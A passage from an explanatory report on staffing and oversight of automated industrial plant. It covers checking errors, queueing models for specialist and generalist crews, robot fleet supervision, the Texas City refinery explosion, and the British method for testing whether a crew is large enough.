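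On the other hand, operators are trained and have much more to lose than students if they miss a fault. They also know which colleagues are reliable, and they can ask each other whether a flow looks right, as reactor crews do when they check each other's actions. Conversation can correct a mistake or spread it, and the partitions in most of these experiments prevented both. A doctoral project described on the University of Aberdeen's *Operational checks* page is investigating how well such checks work in high-risk industry, but it began with definitions and expert interviews, so it doesn't yet answer that question.

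A second operator can also take over during a break or deal with one problem while a colleague handles another. The experiments measured only checking, so they don't show that a control room needs just one person. If the two operators planned for Yggdrasil divide the monitoring, each will have less to watch, but Aker BP won't be able to count either as an independent check on the other.

### Keeping the two checks separate

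Individual accountability has the most direct support, because loafing disappeared when Cymek changed what people expected in experiments in 2018. This would be harder to arrange in a plant than in a laboratory, since a supervisor can't give feedback on a fault that nobody noticed. Airports get around the problem by inserting fake threats into luggage X-rays. Putting false readings on a live control screen could cause a dangerous intervention, so a plant would have to use a simulator or recorded data. Counting how many screens each operator opens would be easier, but it would reward operators for opening screens even if they weren't paying attention.

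Another option is to hide the first result until the second person has reached a conclusion. The same could be done when the first checker is an AI system, since an operator at Evonik Oxeno who reviews the model's recommendation is in much the same position as an inspector looking at someone else's marks. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through. The experiments in *Idle Minds* found that AI's effect on loafing varied with the circumstances, so the problem isn't inevitable. If the operator wrote down her own setting before seeing the recommendation, the company could see whether her judgement added anything. Doing this every time would add to her workload, but one recommendation in twenty might be manageable.

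The company can also give the two people different duties. Research on social loafing suggests that people try harder when their contribution doesn't duplicate someone else's, but none of these experiments tested divided duties in plant monitoring. The clearest advantage of dividing duties is that it can expose faults that two people reading the same screen would both miss. The console operator can compare valve commands with flows while the field operator reads gauges on the equipment. If his readings revealed half of the 40 hidden faults in the earlier table, the pair would miss about 24 faults in 1,000 instead of 44. He can't watch every gauge continuously, so this works best for faults that develop over several hours.

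## Dividing interventions among specialists or a shared pool

A company can assign each person one kind of fault, or let everyone handle every kind and take whichever fault has waited longest. Sharing makes waits much shorter if it doesn't slow people down, but a moderate slowdown cancels that advantage. In experiments with people operating robots, the benefits of sharing were less clear than the calculations predict.

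### Three specialists or three generalists

Suppose a plant has mechanical, instrument and software faults. Faults of each kind arrive at random, averaging two an hour, and take an average of 20 minutes each to handle. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. Few real plants have this many faults, but the high rate keeps the arithmetic simple.

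With one specialist for each kind, each has 40 minutes of work an hour, so utilisation *U* is two-thirds. The formula for one person, from the first section, gives:

average wait = 20 × (2/3) / (1/3) = 40 minutes

For three generalists sharing one queue, the calculation uses a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. Let *a* be the hours of work that arrive each hour. Six faults of a third of an hour each make *a* = 2, and *U* is *a*/3, or two-thirds as before. For three people:

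*X* = (*a*³ / 6) / (1 − *U*)

chance that a fault has to wait = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *X*)

average wait = chance of waiting × average handling time / (3 × (1 − *U*))

Here *X* is 4, so the chance of waiting is 4/9. The average wait is 4/9 × 20 / 1, or about 9 minutes.

The generalists do exactly as much work as the specialists, but with generalists a fault never waits for one person while another is free. With specialists, this happens to 37% of faults. For two-thirds of faults, the assigned specialist is busy, and in five-ninths of those cases at least one of the other two is idle.

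Sharing also protects the plant from longer waits when the mix of faults changes. If the three kinds arrive 2.5, 2 and 1.5 times an hour, the average waits for their specialists are 100, 40 and 20 minutes, and the average across all faults is an hour. The generalists still receive six faults an hour in total, so the average wait for a generalist stays at 9 minutes.

### What cancels the advantage

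A generalist may well be slower, because she gets only a third as much practice at each kind of fault as a specialist. If generalists need 25 minutes per fault, *a* rises to 2.5 and utilisation to 83%. *X* is then 15.6, the chance of waiting is 70%, and the average wait is 35 minutes. With the repair included, the total is 60 minutes, the same as for specialists. At 26 minutes per fault, the total is about 75 minutes. At 30 minutes per fault, the work fills all three people's time and the queue grows without limit.

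A fault that needs more than one specialist adds to the workload of each. Suppose a quarter of the faults must also go to a second specialist, these extra jobs are spread evenly among the three specialists, and each takes another 20 minutes on average. Each specialist then receives 2.5 jobs an hour instead of 2. Utilisation rises from 67% to 83%, and the average wait per job rises from 40 minutes to 100.

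| Design | Utilisation | Average wait | Wait plus repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 20 minutes per fault | 67% | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Generalists, 20 minutes per fault | 67% | 9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Generalists, 25 minutes per fault | 83% | 35 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Specialists, a quarter of faults need a second visit | 83% | 100 minutes per visit | 150 minutes over all visits |

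The last row is partly unfair to specialists, because generalists might have to do the extra work too. Their average fault would then also take 25 minutes to repair, and the wait and repair together would take roughly an hour. Specialists would still take much longer, at 150 minutes, because a fault that needs two of them has to wait in two long queues.

A manager deciding between the designs therefore needs to know how much slower a generalist would be and how often faults involve more than one specialism. The frequency of such faults should be easier to find, since repair logs usually show who worked on each fault.

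### When faults arrive in bursts

The time saved by sharing also depends on how irregularly the work arrives. If each specialist received a fault exactly every 30 minutes and always took 20 minutes to fix it, no fault would wait and sharing could save no time.

*Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2015) reports an experiment that varied how work was divided and how it arrived. Ten teams of three people each ran a simulated search and rescue mission with nine vehicles. Three vehicles scouted unknown contacts, three dropped aid to friendly ones and three neutralised threats. Each person controlled all three vehicles of one type in specialist teams, and one vehicle of each type in generalist teams. Sixteen contacts appeared during a session, either at 30-second intervals or in two bursts.

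Specialist teams finished tasks sooner when contacts appeared steadily, but generalist teams did better when contacts came in bursts. Specialists also did better overall, though that result is doubtful because the reported test statistic is too small for the reported significance level. The difference between steady and bursty arrivals fits the queueing argument better, since generalists can help one another through a burst.

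The generalists lost time to duplicated work and coordination, which the queueing formula leaves out. In their teams, two operators sent vehicles to the same contact about 17 times a session on average, compared with 10 in specialist teams. The generalists also typed messages to settle who should take what. In a second experiment, tools for sharing information reduced this duplication and the operators' workload, and improved performance. A plant with a shared pool would need something similar, such as a list on which each person claims a fault before starting work on it.

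### How many robots one person can manage

Researchers who study robot fleets use the same reasoning to estimate a span, which they call *fan-out*: the number of robots one person can manage. The calculation uses the time a robot runs on its own and the time a person needs to put it right. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 paper on military swarms, gives the formula as:

fan-out = (time running alone + intervention time) / intervention time

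A robot that runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of help has a fan-out of five, because the operator can attend to four others before the first needs her again. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a system for supervising drones, instead calculates fan-out by dividing the average interval between interventions by the length of an intervention. In three pilot studies, a drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average. About half of these interventions were take-offs after charging, which took about five seconds. The rest were manual control, which took 38 seconds, or route replanning, which took 51. These figures imply a fan-out of between nine and twelve.

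Experiments have found limits of a similar size. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding robots to a simulated search levelled off at about eight, and they thought this number depended heavily on the task.

Fan-out assumes that every robot needs help on schedule. If running and repair times instead vary at random around the same averages, several robots sometimes need help at once and at other times none do. An operator with five of the 20-minute robots is then idle about 20% of the time, yet a robot that needs help waits six minutes for her on average. Adding a sixth robot would raise the average number running from 3.2 to 3.5 but lengthen the average wait to nine minutes.

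Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out, possibly because an extra robot can use the operator's idle moments. But this finding is about how many robots are worth having, and doesn't guarantee that any of them will get help quickly. Where a delay is dangerous, the number of robots one operator can safely supervise may be well below the fan-out.

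The most recent estimate concerns robots that learn by practice. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, trained a robot arm on tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod. The arm practised both the task and its reverse, so that it normally reset the scene itself, and a person stepped in when a reset failed. Over a whole run, which took between 17 and 41 minutes of robot time depending on the task, the person spent only 21 to 45 seconds on recovery. The researchers then estimated the utilisation of one operator shared by *N* such robots:

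utilisation = *N* × intervention time / robot running time

For ten robots, this gives 8.5% for the disk task and 30.8% for the most demanding task, which used a test tube. No one has run the ten robots together, so the figures are extrapolated from one arm in a laboratory.

Qiao and colleagues point out that these averages do not limit how many robots may call at once or how long they may wait. At 30.8% operator utilisation, each of the ten robots needs help about 3% of the time. If their failures are independent, two or more need help at once only about 4% of the time. But if a brief power cut stopped all ten and each took 30 seconds to recover, the last robot would wait four and a half minutes, while the five minutes of work would add only about one percentage point to the operator's utilisation over an eight-hour shift. They propose staggering the robots' cycles and pausing only those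 that are waiting for help, though they haven't measured the benefit. Pausing is reasonable for a robot arm holding a test tube but less so for a distillation column.

### Assigned robots or a shared pool

A company with several operators can assign each of them some of the robots or let them share the whole fleet. Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh, Katia Sycara of Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues compared these arrangements in a series of experiments. Pairs of volunteers supervised 24 simulated robots searching a damaged office building for victims. In some pairs, each person supervised twelve robots, while in others the two shared all 24. When a victim appeared on a robot's camera, the operator had to select that robot, work out where it was and mark the victim's position on a map.

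In the first version, the operators also planned the robots' routes. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, reported that pairs with assigned robots searched a slightly larger area than pairs sharing robots but found no more victims. The group then added robots that planned their own routes. This automation improved performance, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Teams for Teams*, called the effects of team organisation "equivocal".

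One reason is that many pairs who were free to share control of the robots divided them instead. Wang, Lewis and Chien looked more closely at the 30 pairs in the shared pool in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*. Of the 15 pairs who planned routes by hand, nine divided the robots and three controlled the fleet jointly. Of the 15 with automatic route planning, three divided the robots and eight controlled them jointly. The remaining pairs mixed the two strategies. Pairs with joint control found more victims than those who divided the robots, and marked them more accurately, but they also missed more of the victims who appeared on their cameras. Since the pairs chose their own strategy, better operators may have been more willing to share.

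The clearest drawback of sharing was lost context. Nearly half the victim marks in the shared pool led to deletions, compared with about 16% when operators had dedicated robots. An operator who has just switched to a robot has to work out where it is from the map and the camera, which she would roughly know if she had followed it down the corridor. She may also mark a victim her partner has already marked.

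Automation can leave even an operator who never changes robots with less context. In the shared pool, operators whose robots planned their own routes took 31 seconds from selecting a robot to marking a victim, while operators who planned the routes themselves took 19. The operators with automatic planning found more victims, about 16 per session instead of 12, but only because their robots covered more ground. Lewis, Lee and colleagues also concluded in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011) that automatic planning may have weakened situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

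*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, a later study by a different group (Gao, Cummings and Solovey), used the same kind of simulation to test 48 people in pairs. In half the pairs each person was assigned specific robots, and in the other half the two shared a pool. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or errors. Pairs with a pool talked for about three minutes of each 25-minute session, compared with less than one minute for the others, and rated their workload lower. The difference in workload ratings was mainly among the more heavily loaded members of the pairs.

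Load balancing should produce that result, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The workload test appears to have treated 144 ratings as independent, although 48 people gave three each. The deletion result was also less striking than in the earlier work. Pools made 8.3 deletions per session and assigned pairs made 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of these experiments found a benefit from sharing close to the fourfold reduction in waiting in the queueing example. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the operators' main job was to notice victims on camera, and a shared queue does little to help with that. They had expected sharing to help most with rescuing stuck robots, but robots that planned their own routes covered just as much ground without help. A plant would be more likely to benefit from sharing if its operators spent most of their time on discrete faults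 that the system flagged automatically.

When requests form a queue, how they are displayed also affects the operator's performance. Sycara and Lewis report in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* that operators did better with a display of every robot in difficulty than with one that showed a single request at a time, in order of arrival. In a second experiment, where faults took different times to repair, putting the shortest job first also worked better than order of arrival on several measures. A control room could safely use the full display, but taking the shortest job first would be a poor rule if it left a dangerous leak until last because the leak took longest to repair.

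### Autonomous haulage in open-pit mines

Driverless haul trucks have carried ore and waste rock at mines in Western Australia for more than a decade. The people who oversee them share a fleet but have specialist roles. Each truck follows a route on a digital map of the mine and stops if it detects an obstacle or loses contact with the control network.

Job titles vary, but the division of work is broadly similar across mines. A central controller watches the trucks on a map and deals with those that stop or need a decision. The controller may work at the mine or in a city hundreds of kilometres away. Pit staff go to a stopped truck, check what is in front of it, clear fallen rock and recover the truck if it can't restart. Technicians maintain the trucks, sensors and radio network. Other staff update the digital map as digging changes the pit. Graders, water carts and light vehicles often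 still have drivers, who share the roads with the trucks.

The controller oversees many trucks but has a narrow role, and relies on pit staff for physical work. Many stops therefore need two people, like the faults in the queueing example that need a second specialist. The controller can release a truck at once if a camera shows her that the obstacle was only dust. Otherwise, the truck waits for her and then for someone to drive out to it.

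Mining companies rarely publish how many requests a controller handles or how long trucks wait, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose one controller has 30 trucks, each of which needs three minutes of attention every four hours. Her utilisation is 37.5%, and by the formula for one person, a truck waits less than two minutes on average. Then the radio network fails and all 30 trucks stop. If she has to check each truck separately before it restarts, checking them all takes an hour and a half.

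The best-known early accident came from a failure of coordination. In 2014 a driverless truck at a Western Australian mine collided with a water cart, a tanker that a person was driving to keep down dust. The state's mines department reported that the truck had turned across the cart's path and that the driver was not fully aware of the route the control system had assigned to it. It also faulted how the mine managed changes to the roads in that system. The driver needed to know the truck's route, but the people who set it worked elsewhere. Adding a controller would have shortened the queue of stopped trucks, but the driver might still not have known where this truck was going. One collision is not enough to judge whether driverless haulage is safer overall, particularly since it also removes truck drivers from the pit.

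### What the queue leaves out

The queueing formulas assume that one fault doesn't make another more likely. The power cut and the radio failure break that assumption, and so does a process plant in which one unit feeds the next. A shared pool handles a burst of one kind of fault better than specialists do, because all three people can work on it. Neither arrangement works well when faults greatly outnumber people.

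The formulas also leave out travel. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) models a simulated farm where one person leaves a control centre to help weeding robots in difficulty, and counts all the time away from the centre as work. In the example with three kinds of fault, five minutes of travel per fault would raise the specialists' average wait from 40 minutes to 125, and the generalists' from 9 to 35. The company could instead give each generalist one area of the site. If that eliminated the travel, a fault would wait 40 minutes on average and take 20 to repair, for the same 60-minute total as with the travelling pool. Each generalist would also know the equipment in their area better.

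The formulas' most serious omission is monitoring, because a fault can wait in a queue only after someone or something has detected it. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) distinguishes between robot operators who watch camera feeds continuously and those who respond to alerts. The formulas fit the work of operators who respond to alerts, but not of those who watch feeds, because nobody is watching while the operator makes a repair.

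Sharing can make this worse. Suppose the three people in the example also have to watch the plant whenever they are free. On average, two of them are busy under either design. But three specialists are all busy 30% of the time, while three equally fast generalists are all busy 44% of the time, because they never leave a fault waiting while one of them is free. If the company takes one generalist out of the pool to watch the screens, the other two have exactly enough repairs to fill all their time, and their queue grows without limit. To keep both the short waits and the monitoring, the company would have to hire a fourth person.

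## The Texas City explosion and the UK test for safe staffing

On 23 March 2005, one console operator at BP's refinery in Texas City was running three process units, one of which was starting up, when a distillation tower overfilled. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. Wright and King (2020) cite the accident in *Safe staffing levels* as an example of how staffing can contribute to a disaster. The operator had too much to do, but he was also short of sleep, had never been trained for the situation, and was relying on an instrument that showed the level in the tower falling while it was rising.

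Four years earlier, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had published a test that companies could use to check whether a crew was too small. Assessors use it to work out whether the people on duty could detect a dangerous fault, diagnose it and make the plant safe in time, but it doesn't calculate how many people a plant needs.

### One console operator and three units

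The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, published its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, in 2007. The report describes who was on duty and what each person was doing. After a month of maintenance, BP was restarting part of an isomerisation unit, which makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. This part included a 52-metre tower that separates a hydrocarbon mixture called raffinate into light and heavy products. The console operator also ran two neighbouring units from the same control room.

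BP had once measured this job by timing the tasks an observer could see and allowing up to a minute between them. With all three units running steadily, the work took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, a utilisation of 87.5%, which left the operator little time for anything unusual. At that utilisation, a ten-minute job would wait 70 minutes on average, according to the queueing formula for one person.

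A start-up takes far more manual control and judgement than steady running. The Board cites a study in which operators' workload more than doubled during upsets. If each unit normally accounted for a third of the 10.5 hours and the start-up doubled the work on one of them, the console operator had 14 hours of work in a 12-hour shift.

The isomerisation unit had five field operators that day instead of the usual one. Three of them were new to the unit, and the people who could have shared the console work were busy elsewhere.

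| Person | Experience | During the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Console operator | Six years at the console | Ran all three units |
| Lead operator | More than nine years, mostly at the console | Managed contractors, looked for parts and trained two new operators |
| First supervisor | 20 years on the unit | Left at 10:47 for a family emergency |
| Second supervisor | None on the unit | Worked mainly on a neighbouring unit |
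| Two process technicians | Knew the console and field jobs | Worked on a neighbouring unit |

At least four people at the refinery that morning therefore knew how to help with the start-up. BP's guideline called for experienced staff on every unit during a start-up, but nobody replaced the supervisor who left. The extra field operators increased the total oversight hours but did not reduce the peak workload of the person at the console.

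### Ten years of cuts and warnings

In 1994 Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before merging with BP, compared its staffing with an industry benchmark. It concluded that cutting headcount by 18% there and at a second refinery would save $22 million to $33 million, and that matching the leanest refineries would require a 31% cut. Crews of that size would have nobody in reserve to cover absences or peaks in work such as emergency shutdowns. Wright and King warn against using benchmarks this way, because staffing levels taken from other sites may not meet a particular plant's needs.

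Two years later, in an Amoco staffing assessment, operators said that minimum crews couldn't manage upsets like those the refinery had already had. After the merger BP cut fixed costs by nearly 25%, and in 1999 it combined the console jobs for the aromatics and isomerisation units. The safety review of that change recommended an extra console operator for critical stages of start-ups and shutdowns. In 2001 BP added a third unit to the same console, and the reviewers again called for two console operators during any planned start-up. BP didn't apply this to the raffinate section, where its procedure brought in a second person only for certain steps, such as when another unit was starting up at the same time.

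Another warning came five months before the explosion, when an experienced supervisor emailed managers that the three units needed two console operators to run safely, particularly during upsets. Each addition to the console could be defended on the assumption that the operator would get help when the work became abnormal. BP kept the saving but never made that help a fixed part of the start-up.

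### How the tower overfilled

During the night shift, the lead operator began filling the tower from a small satellite control room beside the unit. He briefly told the night console operator what he had done, then left about an hour early. At six o'clock, with the lead operator gone, the night console operator passed on what little he knew to the day console operator. The logbook had one line about it: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with."

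A second misunderstanding followed. Some storage tanks were full, and the day console operator believed he had been told not to send the heavy product to storage, while the field operators understood that the instruction was about the light product. The console operator closed the valve at the bottom of the tower, and at 9:51 the crew resumed pumping liquid in.

The level transmitter could measure only a short span near the bottom of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that span, the transmitter gave a wrong reading that slowly fell.

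| Time | Reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The console operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the reading seemed normal. A separate high-level alarm had failed during the night without anyone noticing. A field operator could have checked the level through the sight glass, but it had been too dirty to read for years.

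The operator could still have found the problem by comparing the flow in with the flow out. Liquid was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day. The outflow meter showed about 4,100, although the Board concluded that nothing was leaving. Even using the wrong outflow figure, he would have calculated that about 2,000 barrels had accumulated in the unit by 12:59, when liquid began to leave. But the two flows appeared on different screens, the control system didn't calculate the difference, and BP hadn't taught its operators to calculate it.

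Around 12:40 the pressure in the tower rose. The crew reduced the heat, and the console operator, worried that no liquid was leaving, began to open the bottom valve. This was the right action, but it came too late and for a few minutes made things worse, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid going in, so the contents expanded faster. At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top into the pipe that led to the relief valves. The valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it. At 13:20 the vapour ignited, probably at an idling pickup truck.

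### What the Board attributed to staffing

Staffing is one of nine conditions the U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists to explain why the crew filled the tower for three hours without emptying it. The others include poor communication, faulty instruments, a poorly designed display, weak supervision, fatigue and inadequate training. Among the root causes, the Board groups staffing with training and work schedules, and lists the lack of experienced support during the start-up separately. The other root causes concern equipment, procedures, the reporting of problems, and senior executives' failure to control major hazards and fund safety adequately.

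Several causes had nothing to do with how many people ran the console. An automatic cut-off for the feed could have stopped the tower from overfilling, and a flare could have burned the escaping vapour. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 37 metres to the vent. BP could have prevented most or all of the deaths by putting the trailers further from the vent, however badly the start-up went.

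Fatigue is harder to separate from staffing. The console operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The Board concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the crew's judgement and kept them focused on the pressure instead of its cause. It also quotes an independent panel that found overtime at the refinery averaged 27% and considered this a symptom of understaffing. But the 29-day run came from the maintenance schedule, which set no limit on consecutive days, so a second console operator on that schedule would have been just as tired.

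The best evidence that a second console operator would not have prevented the explosion is that the lead operator also failed to realise the tower was overfilling. He had more console experience than the console operator, could follow the unit on a computer in the satellite control room, and discussed the pressure with the console operator at about 12:40. He had the same faulty reading to go on, but he was also looking after contractors and trainees. Someone whose only job was the start-up would have had three hours to wonder where the liquid was going. A second operator would therefore have improved the odds, though nobody can estimate by how much, and would have helped far more with a working level gauge.

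BP at first put more weight on the crew's conduct. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that the company's investigation named the failure to follow procedures as a critical factor. The crew did depart from the written procedure, but so had earlier crews. In 15 of the unit's 19 start-ups over five years, including the last one, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of the transmitter. They did so because they knew that too low a level could damage the furnace. Nobody had taught them the danger of too high a level.

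The Board recommended that the refinery add console operators during start-ups, have knowledgeable supervisors or technical staff present, and consider staffing whenever it reviewed the hazards of start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. It asked the federal workplace safety regulator to require companies to review safety before changing staffing levels or losing experienced staff. It also asked the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union to develop limits on working hours, and the institute published a fatigue standard in 2010. None of the recommendations sets a maximum number of units for one console operator.

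### How the British test works

*Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) sets out the method its authors developed at the consultancy Entec. The Health and Safety Executive had commissioned the work after noticing that chemical companies were shrinking their operating teams. The method covers the response to hazardous incidents, because a crew that copes easily with a normal shift may be too small to handle an incident.

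A company starts by choosing scenarios, which must include those with the worst consequences and those that give operators the most work. These can be different events. A large leak may be deadly but obvious, while a power failure may do less harm but set off every alarm in the control room.

For each scenario, a team that includes experienced and inexperienced operators from different shifts works through eight decision trees. Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers. The tree on staffing the control room begins by asking whether someone is always there. If the operator sometimes leaves, the team records where he goes, how long he may be away, how an alarm would reach him and whether there is a reliable back-up. It then compares his longest absence with the shortest time in which the scenario could become unrecoverable. The underlying condition is roughly:

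time to detect + time to diagnose + time to recover < time until the crew can no longer recover the plant

Suppose that a pump failure becomes unrecoverable after 20 minutes. The console operator needs five minutes to work out what is wrong, and a field operator needs eight to reach and close a valve. That leaves the crew seven minutes to notice the fault. If the console operator may be away for 15 minutes with no pager, the arrangement fails, however skilled he is.

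The decision trees assess whether a response is physically possible. A crew can pass them and still respond badly because its members are exhausted or have never practised. The second part of the method therefore uses twelve "ladders" to grade individual and organisational factors such as fatigue, teamwork, training, clarity of roles, willingness to start an emergency shutdown and the management of change. Each ladder has a line between acceptable and unacceptable grades.

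On the training ladder, the lowest grade, Z, describes a site with no structured programme, where colleagues train new operators informally. Grade W requires regular refresher training on major hazards. Grade D also requires an individual development plan for each operator, and grade B requires operators to rehearse major hazards regularly in a simulator or a desktop exercise. To earn an A, a site must also review its training whenever the process or the staffing changes. The letters skip from D to W, presumably because the line between passing and failing falls there.

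A company that wants to change its staffing first grades the existing arrangement and then the proposed one. It revises the plan until the grade is at least as good as before, and checks again within six months of the change. A manager can therefore cut a post, but has to show what will replace the work its holder did in an emergency.

### Why the method gives no optimum number

Brabazon and Conlin state that the method identifies crews that are too small but doesn't calculate the minimum or optimum crew size. One reason is that a failure can have several remedies. The company in the pump example could hire a second console operator, but it could also buy a pager, forbid long absences or install an automatic shut-off. The failed question shows what is missing, and the company chooses the remedy.

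It is just as hard to work out a staffing number from a pass. If a crew of four passes, a crew of three might pass too. A company could keep removing people on paper until the crew failed, but the smallest crew to pass would be adequate only for the scenarios the company had chosen. The ladder grades can't be added up either, because there is no formula for how many extra operators would make up for poor training. Finding the optimal crew size would also require the cost of each post and the probability of each accident, and the method estimates neither.

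Most of the evidence for the method is about whether people can use it. After trials that included three case studies, Brabazon and Conlin judged it practical and hard to manipulate. That doesn't show whether companies that pass have fewer accidents than those that fail.

### An illustration using the Texas City start-up

The table below applies the six principles behind the decision trees to the start-up. It is an illustration based on facts the investigators established afterwards, not an assessment by BP or a regulator.

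| Principle | On 23 March 2005 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators supervise the process continuously | The console operator rarely took breaks and ate at the console | Pass |
| Distractions are few | About 25 people held a meeting in the control room from 12:45 | Fail |
| Information for diagnosis is available, correct and clear | Wrong level reading, failed alarm, unreadable sight glass | Fail |
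| Communication links are reliable | Radio and telephone worked, though people misunderstood each other | Pass |
| Staff who help with diagnosis can come in time | Supervisor not replaced, technicians on another unit | Fail |
| Operators can concentrate on recovery | The console operator still had two other units to run | Fail |

The first row shows the limits of the physical questions. The console operator was always present because he was working 29 consecutive shifts, which also meant he was getting no rest. Assessors would have to use the fatigue ladder to identify that problem. The second row should also be read with care, because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated the meeting and found no sign that it had affected his decisions. A failed question identifies a weakness, but not necessarily the one that causes an accident.

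The crew would have graded W at best on the training ladder. Refinery audits in 2003 and 2004 found no individual development plans for the unit's operators, which rules out a grade of D. The console operator's records listed only one emergency drill. The refinery had no simulator for these units, although reviewers had asked in 2001 for either a simulator or regular drills.

The main difficulty was detecting the high level, not finding time to respond. The overflow came more than three hours after the restart and 33 minutes after the rise in pressure. A crew that knew the true level could have stopped the feed with a few actions at the console. The most valuable changes would therefore have been to repair the level transmitter and install an automatic cut-off, neither of which would have required an additional operator.

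The test also looks easier in hindsight than it would have been. An assessment team would have had to think of overfilling the tower, and the refinery's 1993 hazard study had not considered the consequences of a high level there. If the team had chosen a fire or a power failure as its scenario, it might have found the shortage of help but probably not the danger from the level reading.

### Alarm rates and what an average hides

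Many companies use a simpler measure of a console operator's load, the number of alarms per operator. The best-known benchmarks come from EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based industry body. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and one every five minutes is manageable. One every two minutes is likely to be too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The benchmarks apply to each person, so if a company merges two consoles that each average one alarm every ten minutes, the remaining operator gets one every five minutes.

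An operator can be overloaded during an upset even when the average alarm rate for the shift is acceptable. A 12-hour shift contains 72 ten-minute periods, so 72 alarms give the acceptable average of one per period. If 60 of them arrive in a single period, the average is the same, but the operator gets an alarm every ten seconds. At 30 seconds an alarm, she would need half an hour to deal with them. EEMUA 191 therefore has separate benchmarks for upsets. Up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, and more than 100 are definitely excessive.

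The alarm rate during a 1994 refinery accident at Milford Haven in Wales far exceeded these figures. As at Texas City, operators pumped liquid into a distillation tower for hours while its outlet was shut. According to the Health and Safety Executive, the two Milford Haven operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

Texas City had nearly the opposite problem with alarms. The main high-level alarm had been on since the night shift, and operators expected it because it had gone off 65 times in 19 start-ups. The back-up alarm in the tower and the one in the vent drum never sounded. When the relief valves opened, the console operator took the silence of the drum alarm as evidence that the tower wasn't overflowing. An alarm count measures the demands on an operator but not whether the alarms work, so an operator can have a comfortable alarm rate and still be uninformed.

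### Automated plant and the people outside the control room

The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) is a user guide to the British test, with advice on applying it to automated plant. It adds a ladder for operating such plant safely, with separate questions for operators and managers. An employee of BP's British oil business chaired the working group that oversaw the guide, which came out eleven months before the explosion. People in one part of the company therefore knew how to test whether a crew could handle abnormal conditions, while another part was running start-ups without the second console operator its own reviewers had asked for.

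Automation changes which scenarios are worth testing. At a plant like Fadhili, a demanding scenario would be a sensor that drifts while an AI agent keeps adjusting the process in response to the false reading. The assessors would need to know how long the agent's adjustments could mask the fault, and whether the operator could still run the unit by hand after finding it. The principle about timely help applies to Yggdrasil, where Havtil found no criteria for when the two control-room operators should call on the support team.

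Wright and King, writing for the same institute, criticise the 2001 method as too narrow. They say it covers what control-room staff need to identify and respond to alarms, but leaves out maintenance staff, field operators who inspect leaks and emergency teams. They add that it doesn't necessarily allow for shift patterns, administrative duties or the replacement of people who leave. This criticism is somewhat harsh, because Brabazon and Conlin reported that their case studies often required an assessment of the whole shift team and that the method suited this. But the method's questions do start from the control room, so a company could pass while its only instrument technician was about to retire. At Texas City, the repairs that technicians never made mattered at least as much as the console operator's workload.

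The wider guide that Wright and King described in 2020 was still in development. Under its method, a company lists a site's demanding activities, including emergencies and maintenance, works out who must do what and when, and then adds supervision, shift cover and other duties. In their example, four people spend about 25% of their time on other duties, so the company needs a fifth person. Five people are enough if the other duties are a fixed amount of work. If the fifth person also spends a quarter of the time on them, the five do only 3.75 people's worth of operating work, and the company needs a sixth.

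In one of their case studies, a site that was closing down had fewer operators on each shift but still needed a constant water supply. If the supply failed, the remaining staff had an hour to fetch and connect hoses, start generators and pumps, and open a valve. The assessors placed each task and person on a timeline, estimated the times in a desktop walkthrough, and set a minimum crew that included field engineers as well as control-room staff.

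Estimates like these are reasonable for laying hoses, which people can time, but much weaker for diagnosis, where the time depends on whether anyone thinks of the right explanation. The Texas City crew would probably have estimated that they would notice an overfull tower within a few minutes. Wright and King accept that a company may need to run a physical exercise when the times or the staff's abilities are uncertain. The nuclear industry has gone further by timing crews of different sizes in simulated control rooms.

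## Crew-size experiments in simulated reactor control rooms

Researchers in Halden, Norway, found in 2022 and 2023 that three-person crews running simulated nuclear reactors noticed an abnormal rise in reactor power within seconds, while two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes. The operators' workload ratings did not differ systematically between the two crew sizes, so a company that relied on those ratings would have seen no reason to employ a third person.

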